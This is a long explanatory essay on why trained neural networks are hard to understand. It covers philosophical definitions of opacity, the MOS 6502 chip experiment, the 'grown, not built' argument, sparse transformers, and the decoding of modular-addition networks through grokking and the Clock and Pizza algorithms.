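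Beisbart criticises the definition on this point. He argues that if the elements are small, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters, whereas if they are large, they matter, but a scientist may be able to know them all. He also discusses a revision by Durán and Formanek (2018), under which a process of justification is opaque if people can't check by hand that it is correct. The clerk has checked the network's computation by hand, so the network isn't opaque to the clerk by this standard.

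Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is a climate model that projected a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the equations and the starting conditions but would find it extremely hard to work out how that figure would change under different assumptions about clouds. This definition fits the clerk's situation much better, because having every step doesn't make the outcome easy to understand. But it is less exact than Humphreys's, because there is no unit for measuring difficulty.

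Opacity can also have more ordinary causes. As Doboszewski and Elder explain, Burrell (2016) separates secrecy, lack of technical training, and scale and complexity. They cite COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box because its owner keeps it private, even though its documentation suggests that it isn't too complex to follow. Publishing the program would remove the secrecy, and a course in statistics would help a judge who couldn't read it. Neither measure would help much with Large 4, because its file is already public and experts have as much trouble understanding it as everyone else.

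Creel divides the subject by what a person could know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Even people who write all the code can lose functional transparency. Climate modellers add local fixes that make a model work but have no theoretical motivation, and in time nobody can be sure what algorithm the whole program follows. Creel adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Developers know the first, gradient descent, in full, so only the learned algorithm is obscure to them. The clerk can read the short code that runs the transformer and has something close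 to run transparency, apart from the details of the hardware, but lacks functional transparency for the learned algorithm.

Boge (2022) makes a related distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned. How-opacity, which Stein and Raidl relate to their own "learning opacity", concerns how the data change the network's calculation during training, while what-opacity concerns what the trained network has learned. Someone could watch every weight change during training and still not know what the final network detects in a picture. Conversely, researchers can describe what an induction head does more confidently than they can explain why it forms so suddenly.

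### A chip that people already understand

A method for understanding brains or networks is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. The chip has 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, worked out every connection and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, while recording about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

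Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and a decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals. These signals switch on other parts, including registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would produce a description like this.

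An algorithm first sorted the chip's transistors into several types by their connections. Some of these types corresponded to jobs such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

Then they disabled transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not all. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong does something simple, like helping to add two digits, that the other games happened not to need while starting, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

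Several other methods produced patterns that looked like results from real brains:

- The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves. These were by-products of the calculation.
- A statistical test of which areas influence others found some true connections but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator (the register that holds results) on the other registers in Pitfall.
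- A method that summarises all the activity as six underlying signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither reveals much about how the chip computes.

The experiment is a good test of the definitions. Nothing was secret, the researchers were experts, and 3,510 transistors is a tiny number compared with the parameters of a language model, so such methods can fail even on a small system. The researchers also knew every wire and every switching event. If those are the relevant elements, the chip was never opaque to them in Humphreys's sense. But the analysis failed to find the registers, the adders and the order in which they work, so a useful definition has to treat those as relevant.

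The "Donkey Kong transistor" also shows a weakness in the test for explaining one output. The experiment confirmed that the game would not have started without this transistor, but that result doesn't help anyone predict what the transistor will do in a fourth game. An explanation should therefore also let researchers predict the effect of the same change in cases they didn't use to find the explanation.

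The study has limits as evidence about neural networks. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, and they write that the damage experiments could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neural network researchers can choose inputs that isolate one task, and they can change an activation to any value instead of only switching a part off. The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard analysis don't automatically lead to understanding, but it doesn't show that better methods must also fail.

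### Is the training recipe the explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording propose a way round the problem. They argue that people do understand neural networks, but as products of training rather than as sets of weights. Their argument has six steps:

1. To understand something complex, people need a compact description that they can teach to others and use to build new versions.
2. A system that performs well in a complicated world must contain a great deal of information about that world, and much of it has no shorter form.
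3. Training extracts this information from the data and stores it in the weights.
4. A compact description of what the trained network computes therefore can't perform as well as the network does.
5. The architecture, objective and learning rule do have a compact description, which can simply point to the data.
6. So, at least for now, people understand a network best through the process that produces it.

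The claim that understanding requires a compact description rests partly on experience. Lillicrap and Kording accept that other intelligent beings might reason about things that have no short description, but they think that people so far can't. Their view is supported by the code that defines an object-recognition network and its training, which takes fewer than 100 lines and which students learn from and engineers adapt to new problems.

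Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to show that some knowledge is hard to shorten. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to explain in books how to play it well. Knowledge of the everyday world looks more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that there is a famous song about red ones, and no general principle implies all these facts. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't make sense of even the compressed versions.

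The argument is weakest where it moves from what a network has learned to how it works. A network may need to store a long list of facts about balloons and still use a short procedure to look them up. Lillicrap and Kording accept this possibility when they say that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for trained networks.

Their recipe is also short only because it leaves out the data. They acknowledge that a person who heard the contents and label of every training image would not meaningfully understand the whole collection. If the recipe included the data and the random starting values, it would determine the weights, but it would be very long, and someone would still have to carry out the training to learn anything from it.

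### What the recipe leaves out

The main objection is that the recipe describes how to make a network but not what a particular trained network will do. In the network with two weights, for example, the final weights depended on where they started, and from one starting point training never changed them. A recipe that specifies only "random starting values" fits both a network that works perfectly and one that has learned nothing.

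Keller and Eisenmann write that many abilities of language models surprise even people who know the objective, training data and architecture. One example is reasoning about other people's beliefs. In a standard test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, could solve tasks like this, but Ullman (2023) found that it often failed when he made small changes, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. Newer models may do better. Still, researchers could not have worked out from the instruction to "predict the next token" which version GPT-3.5 would get right, so they had to test it.

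*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers have all the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the complete training history. The paper still treats what it would mean to understand such a network as an open question.

Lillicrap and Kording reasonably reply that the recipe is more useful for making changes. Someone who has the recipe, and not just the weights for one task, can build a network for a different task. A developer who wants a model to write better Dutch can add Dutch text and train it again, without knowing how the model represents Dutch grammar. Knowing how to build networks is a kind of understanding, and it accounts for much of the progress in the field, but people can have a lot of it and still fail most of the tests in the table.

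The difference between knowing how a network was trained and knowing what it computes matters to anyone who has to rely on it. A hospital may want to know whether its cancer classifier uses the tissue or a label in the corner of the scan. If every cancer image in the training data has the label, someone who knows the data can suspect a problem. They can't confirm it from the training code and data, because the same code and images could produce a classifier that uses either one.

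## Whether the lack of a designer explains the lack of understanding

A common explanation for why people can train neural networks without understanding them is that the networks are "grown, not built". The idea comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to start mechanistic interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that a video game character says a line of dialogue because a person programmed it in. The developers of a language model, he argues, only set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does with water, sunlight and a trellis, and the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

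Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar comparison when speaking to Quanta Magazine. A gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

Written out as an argument, the explanation has three steps:

1. People understand an artefact only if someone chose its parts for known purposes.
2. Nobody chose the parts of a trained network for known purposes.
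3. So nobody understands a trained network.

Neither Amodei nor Wattenberg states the argument this strictly, but "grown, not built" fully explains the lack of understanding only if something like the first step is true. The second step is mostly right, since people choose how many attention heads and neurons a network has but not what each one does.

The first step is doubtful. Nobody designed tomato plants, yet botanists have found out by experiment how the leaves make sugar from light and how water rises through the stem. A defender might answer that plants are not artefacts, so it is better to test the step on things that people have made.

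### A decision tree learned from flowers

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, and a computer can learn one from data. A standard exercise uses data that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936 on 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The data give the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts under the petals).

The learning program tries every possible cut-off on all four measurements and keeps the one that leaves the groups least mixed. One way to measure mixing is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the species. For all 150 flowers it is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667. A cut at a petal length of 2.45 cm puts the 50 setosas on one side, with an impurity of 0, and the other two species on the other side, with an impurity of 0.5. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.333, and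 no other cut does better. The program then does the same within the mixed group and cuts at a petal width of 1.75 cm. The tree now has three outcomes:

- petals up to 2.45 cm long: setosa
- longer petals, up to 1.75 cm wide: versicolor
- longer petals, more than 1.75 cm wide: virginica

These rules classify 144 of the 150 flowers correctly. Nobody chose the thresholds 2.45 and 1.75, but the tree is easy to understand. It classifies a flower with petals 5 cm long and 1.6 cm wide as versicolor, and would classify it as virginica if the petals were 1.8 cm wide. A programmer could replace the tree with three lines of code and guarantee that a flower with petals 2 cm long will never be classified as virginica.

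So the first step is false as it stands. People chose the general form of the tree, with one measurement per question, but they also choose the general form of a neural network. The tree is readable because it is small and its inputs have names, whereas a neuron deep in a language model has thousands of unnamed inputs. Size alone can also make trees unreadable. Engineers often combine hundreds of large trees and average their answers, and nobody can follow the result by reading it, even though each question is as clear as the ones about petals.

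### Programs that outlive their authors

Systems that people designed can also be poorly understood. Banks and government offices still run programs whose authors retired long ago, and the people who maintain them can be afraid to change a line.

The computer scientist Peter Naur described how this happens in his essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group of programmers had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A second group wanted to extend it. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group, but they still proposed several patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, when the existing design already offered a simple solution. The first group saw the problem immediately. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the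 first group's help, the old structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the understanding of a program is in the people who built it, and that documents can't fully replace them. On this view, whether somebody still knows the reasons for a program's parts matters more than whether somebody once chose them. But even when a program has been abandoned, a patient newcomer can reconstruct a lot from its variable names, comments and division into files, while the learned parts of a trained network never had anything similar.

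### A circuit that evolved on a chip

The most famous example supporting the argument is an electronic circuit from 1996. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a chip whose wiring depends on a string of bits that a computer can reload at any time. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip, set by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a low voltage for one and a high voltage for the other.

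Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each into the real chip, scored the result, and made a new set by combining and randomly changing the best ones. After several thousand rounds, the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

To find out which of the 100 cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values. He could do this to most of them without harming the circuit's performance, but some of the cells he couldn't hold constant had no connected path to the output. They presumably affected the rest of the circuit by physical means, such as through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out some of the mechanism, but only with a lot of effort.

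This circuit had no designer and was very hard to understand, as the argument predicts. However, the iris tree had no designer either, and 1,800 bits is too few for size to explain the difficulty. The circuit was hard to understand because it evolved without the rules that engineers follow when they design digital chips. Engineers use a clock to keep the parts in step, treat every signal as simply on or off, and let parts affect each other only through wires, so they can ignore most of the physics. Thompson deliberately left out these restrictions to see what evolution would do without them. If he had kept them, evolution would probably have produced a circuit that engineers could analyse with ordinary logic, even though nobody had designed it.

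This suggests a better version of the argument. Engineers limit how the parts of a machine interact because they can only build what they can keep in their heads, but an automatic search doesn't need such limits. Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that nothing in how AI models learn or run is aimed at making them readable to people. If this version is right, people could make networks more readable by restricting the search, without choosing any of the parts.

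### The same weights with two histories

Unlike Thompson's circuit, some neural networks were written by people. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the programs calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

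The compiler builds this from neurons that output 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else, and an attention head that averages these values over the positions so far. Each vector in the network has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the letter is an "x", and one holds the answer. The compiler keeps a label for every number.

Suppose somebody trains a network on this task and happens to get exactly the same weights. This is extremely unlikely but not impossible, and Lindner and colleagues describe their compiled models as arrangements of weights that could in principle be learned. The two files would be identical, and every experiment on them would have the same result. Both networks would be equally hard to read from the numbers alone, but someone with the labels could use them on either network and check them by changing a number and watching the output. The origin of the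 weights therefore can't make the weights themselves easier or harder to read, though it does affect whether anyone has the labels.

Someone who wants to predict a network's answers, explain one of them or replace a part needs to know only what the part does, not why it is there. A critic might object that the parts of the two networks still differ in purpose, because a number in the compiled network is there to mark the letter "x", while the one in the trained network just happens to mark it. Some philosophical accounts do make a part's function depend on its history. But the trained network's number wouldn't be there purely by accident, because training would have strengthened it for reducing the loss.

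Researchers can also add labels after training. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah says he and his colleagues had understood some pieces of trained networks well enough to write the weights by hand. The largest piece they had studied this carefully had about 50,000 parameters.

Real trained networks rarely look like compiled ones, and a second experiment by Lindner and colleagues helps show why. They used gradient descent to compress the compiled networks' vectors without changing the other weights. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers per vector as with 14. In a version with 8 numbers, the important variables mostly kept their own places in the vector, information about letters other than "x" disappeared, and information about position overlapped.

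A network that sorts numbers changed more. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the originals. The compiled version used a separate place to represent each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed version seemed to represent position by the size of a single number. Although this network had a designer and a full set of labels, the labels were partly wrong after some gradient descent.

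### Training for fewer connections

If restrictions matter more than a designer, restricting the training should produce more readable networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after every training step the program set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The share of weights kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the most extreme models. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections.

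The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code.

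Nobody designed the circuit for quotation marks, which has nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head at the end of the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the mark that comes next.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Training produced this circuit, yet it uses the same method as the letter-counting program that Lindner and colleagues wrote and compiled.

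The description also let Gao and colleagues predict that the model would fail on long nested lists. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an average above 0.1 counts as nested. Two open brackets among 12 tokens give 0.17, which is enough, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model did fail on long nested lists, even with none of its parts frozen, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

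These results come from three simple-looking circuits that the researchers chose, and each took about a day of work. On more complex tasks, many parts still had several functions. Freezing the parts outside a circuit at their averages may also leave a circuit that does the task differently from the whole network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues report that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit may take any value that occurs in normal use. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for the bracket circuit, but the others need similar tests.

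Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On one common chip, the units for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together can do about 60 trillion. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability, whereas Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters.

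Because readable models are inefficient to train, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either training them more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues took a first step towards extraction by training a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

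### Later tests of sparse networks

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked non-zero weights at random and asked whether a short description could cover each weight's effect on any text.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing these places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75% of the effect and restoring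 it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions, because otherwise the rule "everywhere" would always pass.

The table gives the share of weights whose rules passed on text that the language model had not seen. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten samples of text.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
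|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (the OpenAI model) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories are the best comparison, because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced most weights to zero. The sparse model has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and even in the best model 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule.

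*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In its small model, trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. To test how readable the neurons were, a language model described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% of the time for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well, where chance would give 50%. One neuron in the sparse model responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

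The drawback was smaller than with sparse weights, at least at this scale. The model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model it matched. A dense model with as many neurons scored only 67%, so the extra neurons don't explain most of the improvement.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dense layers to imitate the sparse ones. The two networks do roughly the same job with different internal parts, which is almost the reverse of the thought experiment with identical weights. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Researchers call this overlap of features superposition.

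The lack of a designer explains why neither network came with a blueprint or a list of parts, and why researchers had to find out by experiment that a neuron responds to loud noises. It also explains why nothing in ordinary training favours parts that people can read. But it can't explain why the dense copy is so much harder to read than the sparse original, since nobody designed the neurons in either network.

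## A small network that has been decoded

The dense copy that Korznikov and colleagues trained was hard to read, but researchers have decoded at least one dense network almost completely. Nobody designed its parts or restricted its connections. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 and 70, which add up to 130, the right answer is 17. This is modular addition, and 113 is the modulus. Hours on a clock work the same way with a modulus of 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

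The network is a single-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own vector of 128 parameters, which start out random, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60. At the equals sign, the network calculates 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

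### Addition as rotation

The method that training produced works like adding angles on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. This is correct because 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

The network doesn't store angles directly. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on a circle, and the calculation has three steps:

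1. The embedding table gives the coordinates of each number. On the 12-hour clock, 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and 7 becomes (−0.87, −0.5).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates. For two angles *x* and *y*, school trigonometry gives cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 here. It also gives sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*, which is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°.
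3. The output tables compare this point with the position of every possible answer. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for an answer of 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, on the opposite side of the clock.

A cosine repeats after each full turn, so the network never has to check whether the sum has passed 12 and subtract.

The second step requires the network to multiply two activations, which a weighted sum can't do. Attention can, because a head multiplies each value vector by a share of the attention, and in this network both the vector and the share depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads compute these products, and the other two mainly make the coordinates larger.

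With 113 numbers, one step around the circle is 360°/113, or about 3.2°. The network also uses circles on which each step is a multiple of this angle. At frequency 14, for example, each step is 14 times as large, about 44.6°, and counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle 14 times. The trained network uses five frequencies *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of answer *c* is approximately

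$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big), \qquad w_k = k \times \frac{360°}{113}$$

where each α is a positive number that sets how much a frequency counts.

A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

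### Evidence for the decoding

Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each wave. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 different frequencies, but the embedding table had sizeable waves at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

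They then compared the network with the formulas. A short formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each of the 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers.

A good fit alone could be misleading. Some transistors in the MOS 6502, for example, tracked the brightness of the screen without controlling it. So the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the trained network and measured the loss. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

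| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
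| Remove those ten weighted sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The strongest evidence is in the last two rows: the network works slightly better with only the ten sums, and does worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The improvements in the table are tiny in practice, since the original network already gave the right answer a probability above 0.999999, but they show that the parts outside the formula contribute nothing useful.

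Four more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting values, used the same general method. The starting values affected details such as the choice of frequencies. Each network used three or four frequencies, and one used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

Few trained networks come this close to passing the test of being replaced by an ordinary program. Even so, when Nanda looked back on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up of the work, he admitted that some details of the model were still not fully understood.

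### Why the network generalised so late

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,830 examples, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 training steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

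In the ordinary loss curves, almost nothing seems to happen during the long wait. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure two other things. The *restricted loss* is the loss when the scores contain only those frequencies. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the scores contain everything else. These measurements divided the training into three phases:

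- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** The training loss fell, and so did the excluded loss. The network was learning the examples without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** The training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was coming to rely on the trigonometric method, even for examples it had already memorised.
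- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The network had therefore learned the general method well before its test results improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that "noise" from the memorised solution had been spoiling the answers.

The switch depended on weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising 3,830 answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric method needs to reach the same training loss, so weight decay gradually favours the trigonometric method. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, their networks never generalised. The amount of data also mattered, because memorising gets harder with every extra example and the trigonometric method doesn't. Networks trained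 on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% still hadn't after 40,000 steps. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

These measurements partly explain why structure can appear so suddenly during training. The inside of the network changed gradually for thousands of steps before the test results changed suddenly. But the researchers still had no general way to predict when the sudden change would come.

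### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with a modulus of 59 and found that a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm. One network had normal attention and used the method described above, which they call the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that every position got the same weight, which prevented the heads from multiplying the two inputs together. This network also solved the task perfectly, using a method they call the Pizza.

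The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but it averages them. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies inside the circle in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs whose answer is 3 lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The areas around the lines are shaped like slices of pizza.

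The network needs absolute values rather than products to treat opposite slices as the same. Two neurons can easily calculate the absolute value of a number. One outputs the number if it is positive, the other outputs the number's negative if that is positive, and the sum of the two outputs is the absolute value.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the exact centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the two sums are 8 and 10, so no calculation on the midpoint can tell them apart. A modulus of 59 has no exact opposites, but it has pairs that come close. The formula for the score has an extra factor that becomes small for such pairs:

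$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

On the 12-hour clock, this factor is 0.97 for 8 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5, which also give 3.

The formula let Zhong and colleagues test which method a network used. In the embedding of the network with fixed attention, they kept one circle at a time and removed the others. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle left, the network answered only 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. The complete network avoids these errors by combining several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The comparison also shows why it is risky to judge an explanation by its fit, since someone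 who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken 75% for an approximate success.

The researchers then gradually varied the attention between fixed and normal. As it got closer to normal, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may use both methods, on different circles.

Many networks used neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that met their strict test for circles, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. Nanda and colleagues had found some version of the trigonometric method in every network that generalised with weight decay, but they had examined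 far fewer networks. Researchers who decode one network therefore still don't know how another does the same task, even if both are always right.

### One account for both methods

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so it is 0, 3, 6 or 9. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it is 3, 7 or 11, so the answer must be 3, the only number in both lists.

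A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. For example, 0, 8 and 16 are close neighbours at frequency 14. A neuron is active when the answer belongs to its group, and combining groups from several frequencies gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. They tested this on networks with one to four layers, including some without attention. In most settings, replacing the neurons with simple waves didn't reduce accuracy.

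Their theory also gives a number of frequencies that is enough. Suppose a network with modulus *n* picks *m* frequencies at random and weights them equally. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a modulus of 113, a probability of one half and a lead of one tenth, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the original design and a modulus of 113 used three to five frequencies.

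The account explains why networks with different methods and frequencies have so much in common. It also offers an explanation of how neurons with a simple cut-off at zero can produce the products in the trigonometric formulas, which Nanda and colleagues had left open. The differences still matter, because someone who wants to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which the networks all approximate the same geometric operation but pass through different intermediate representations.

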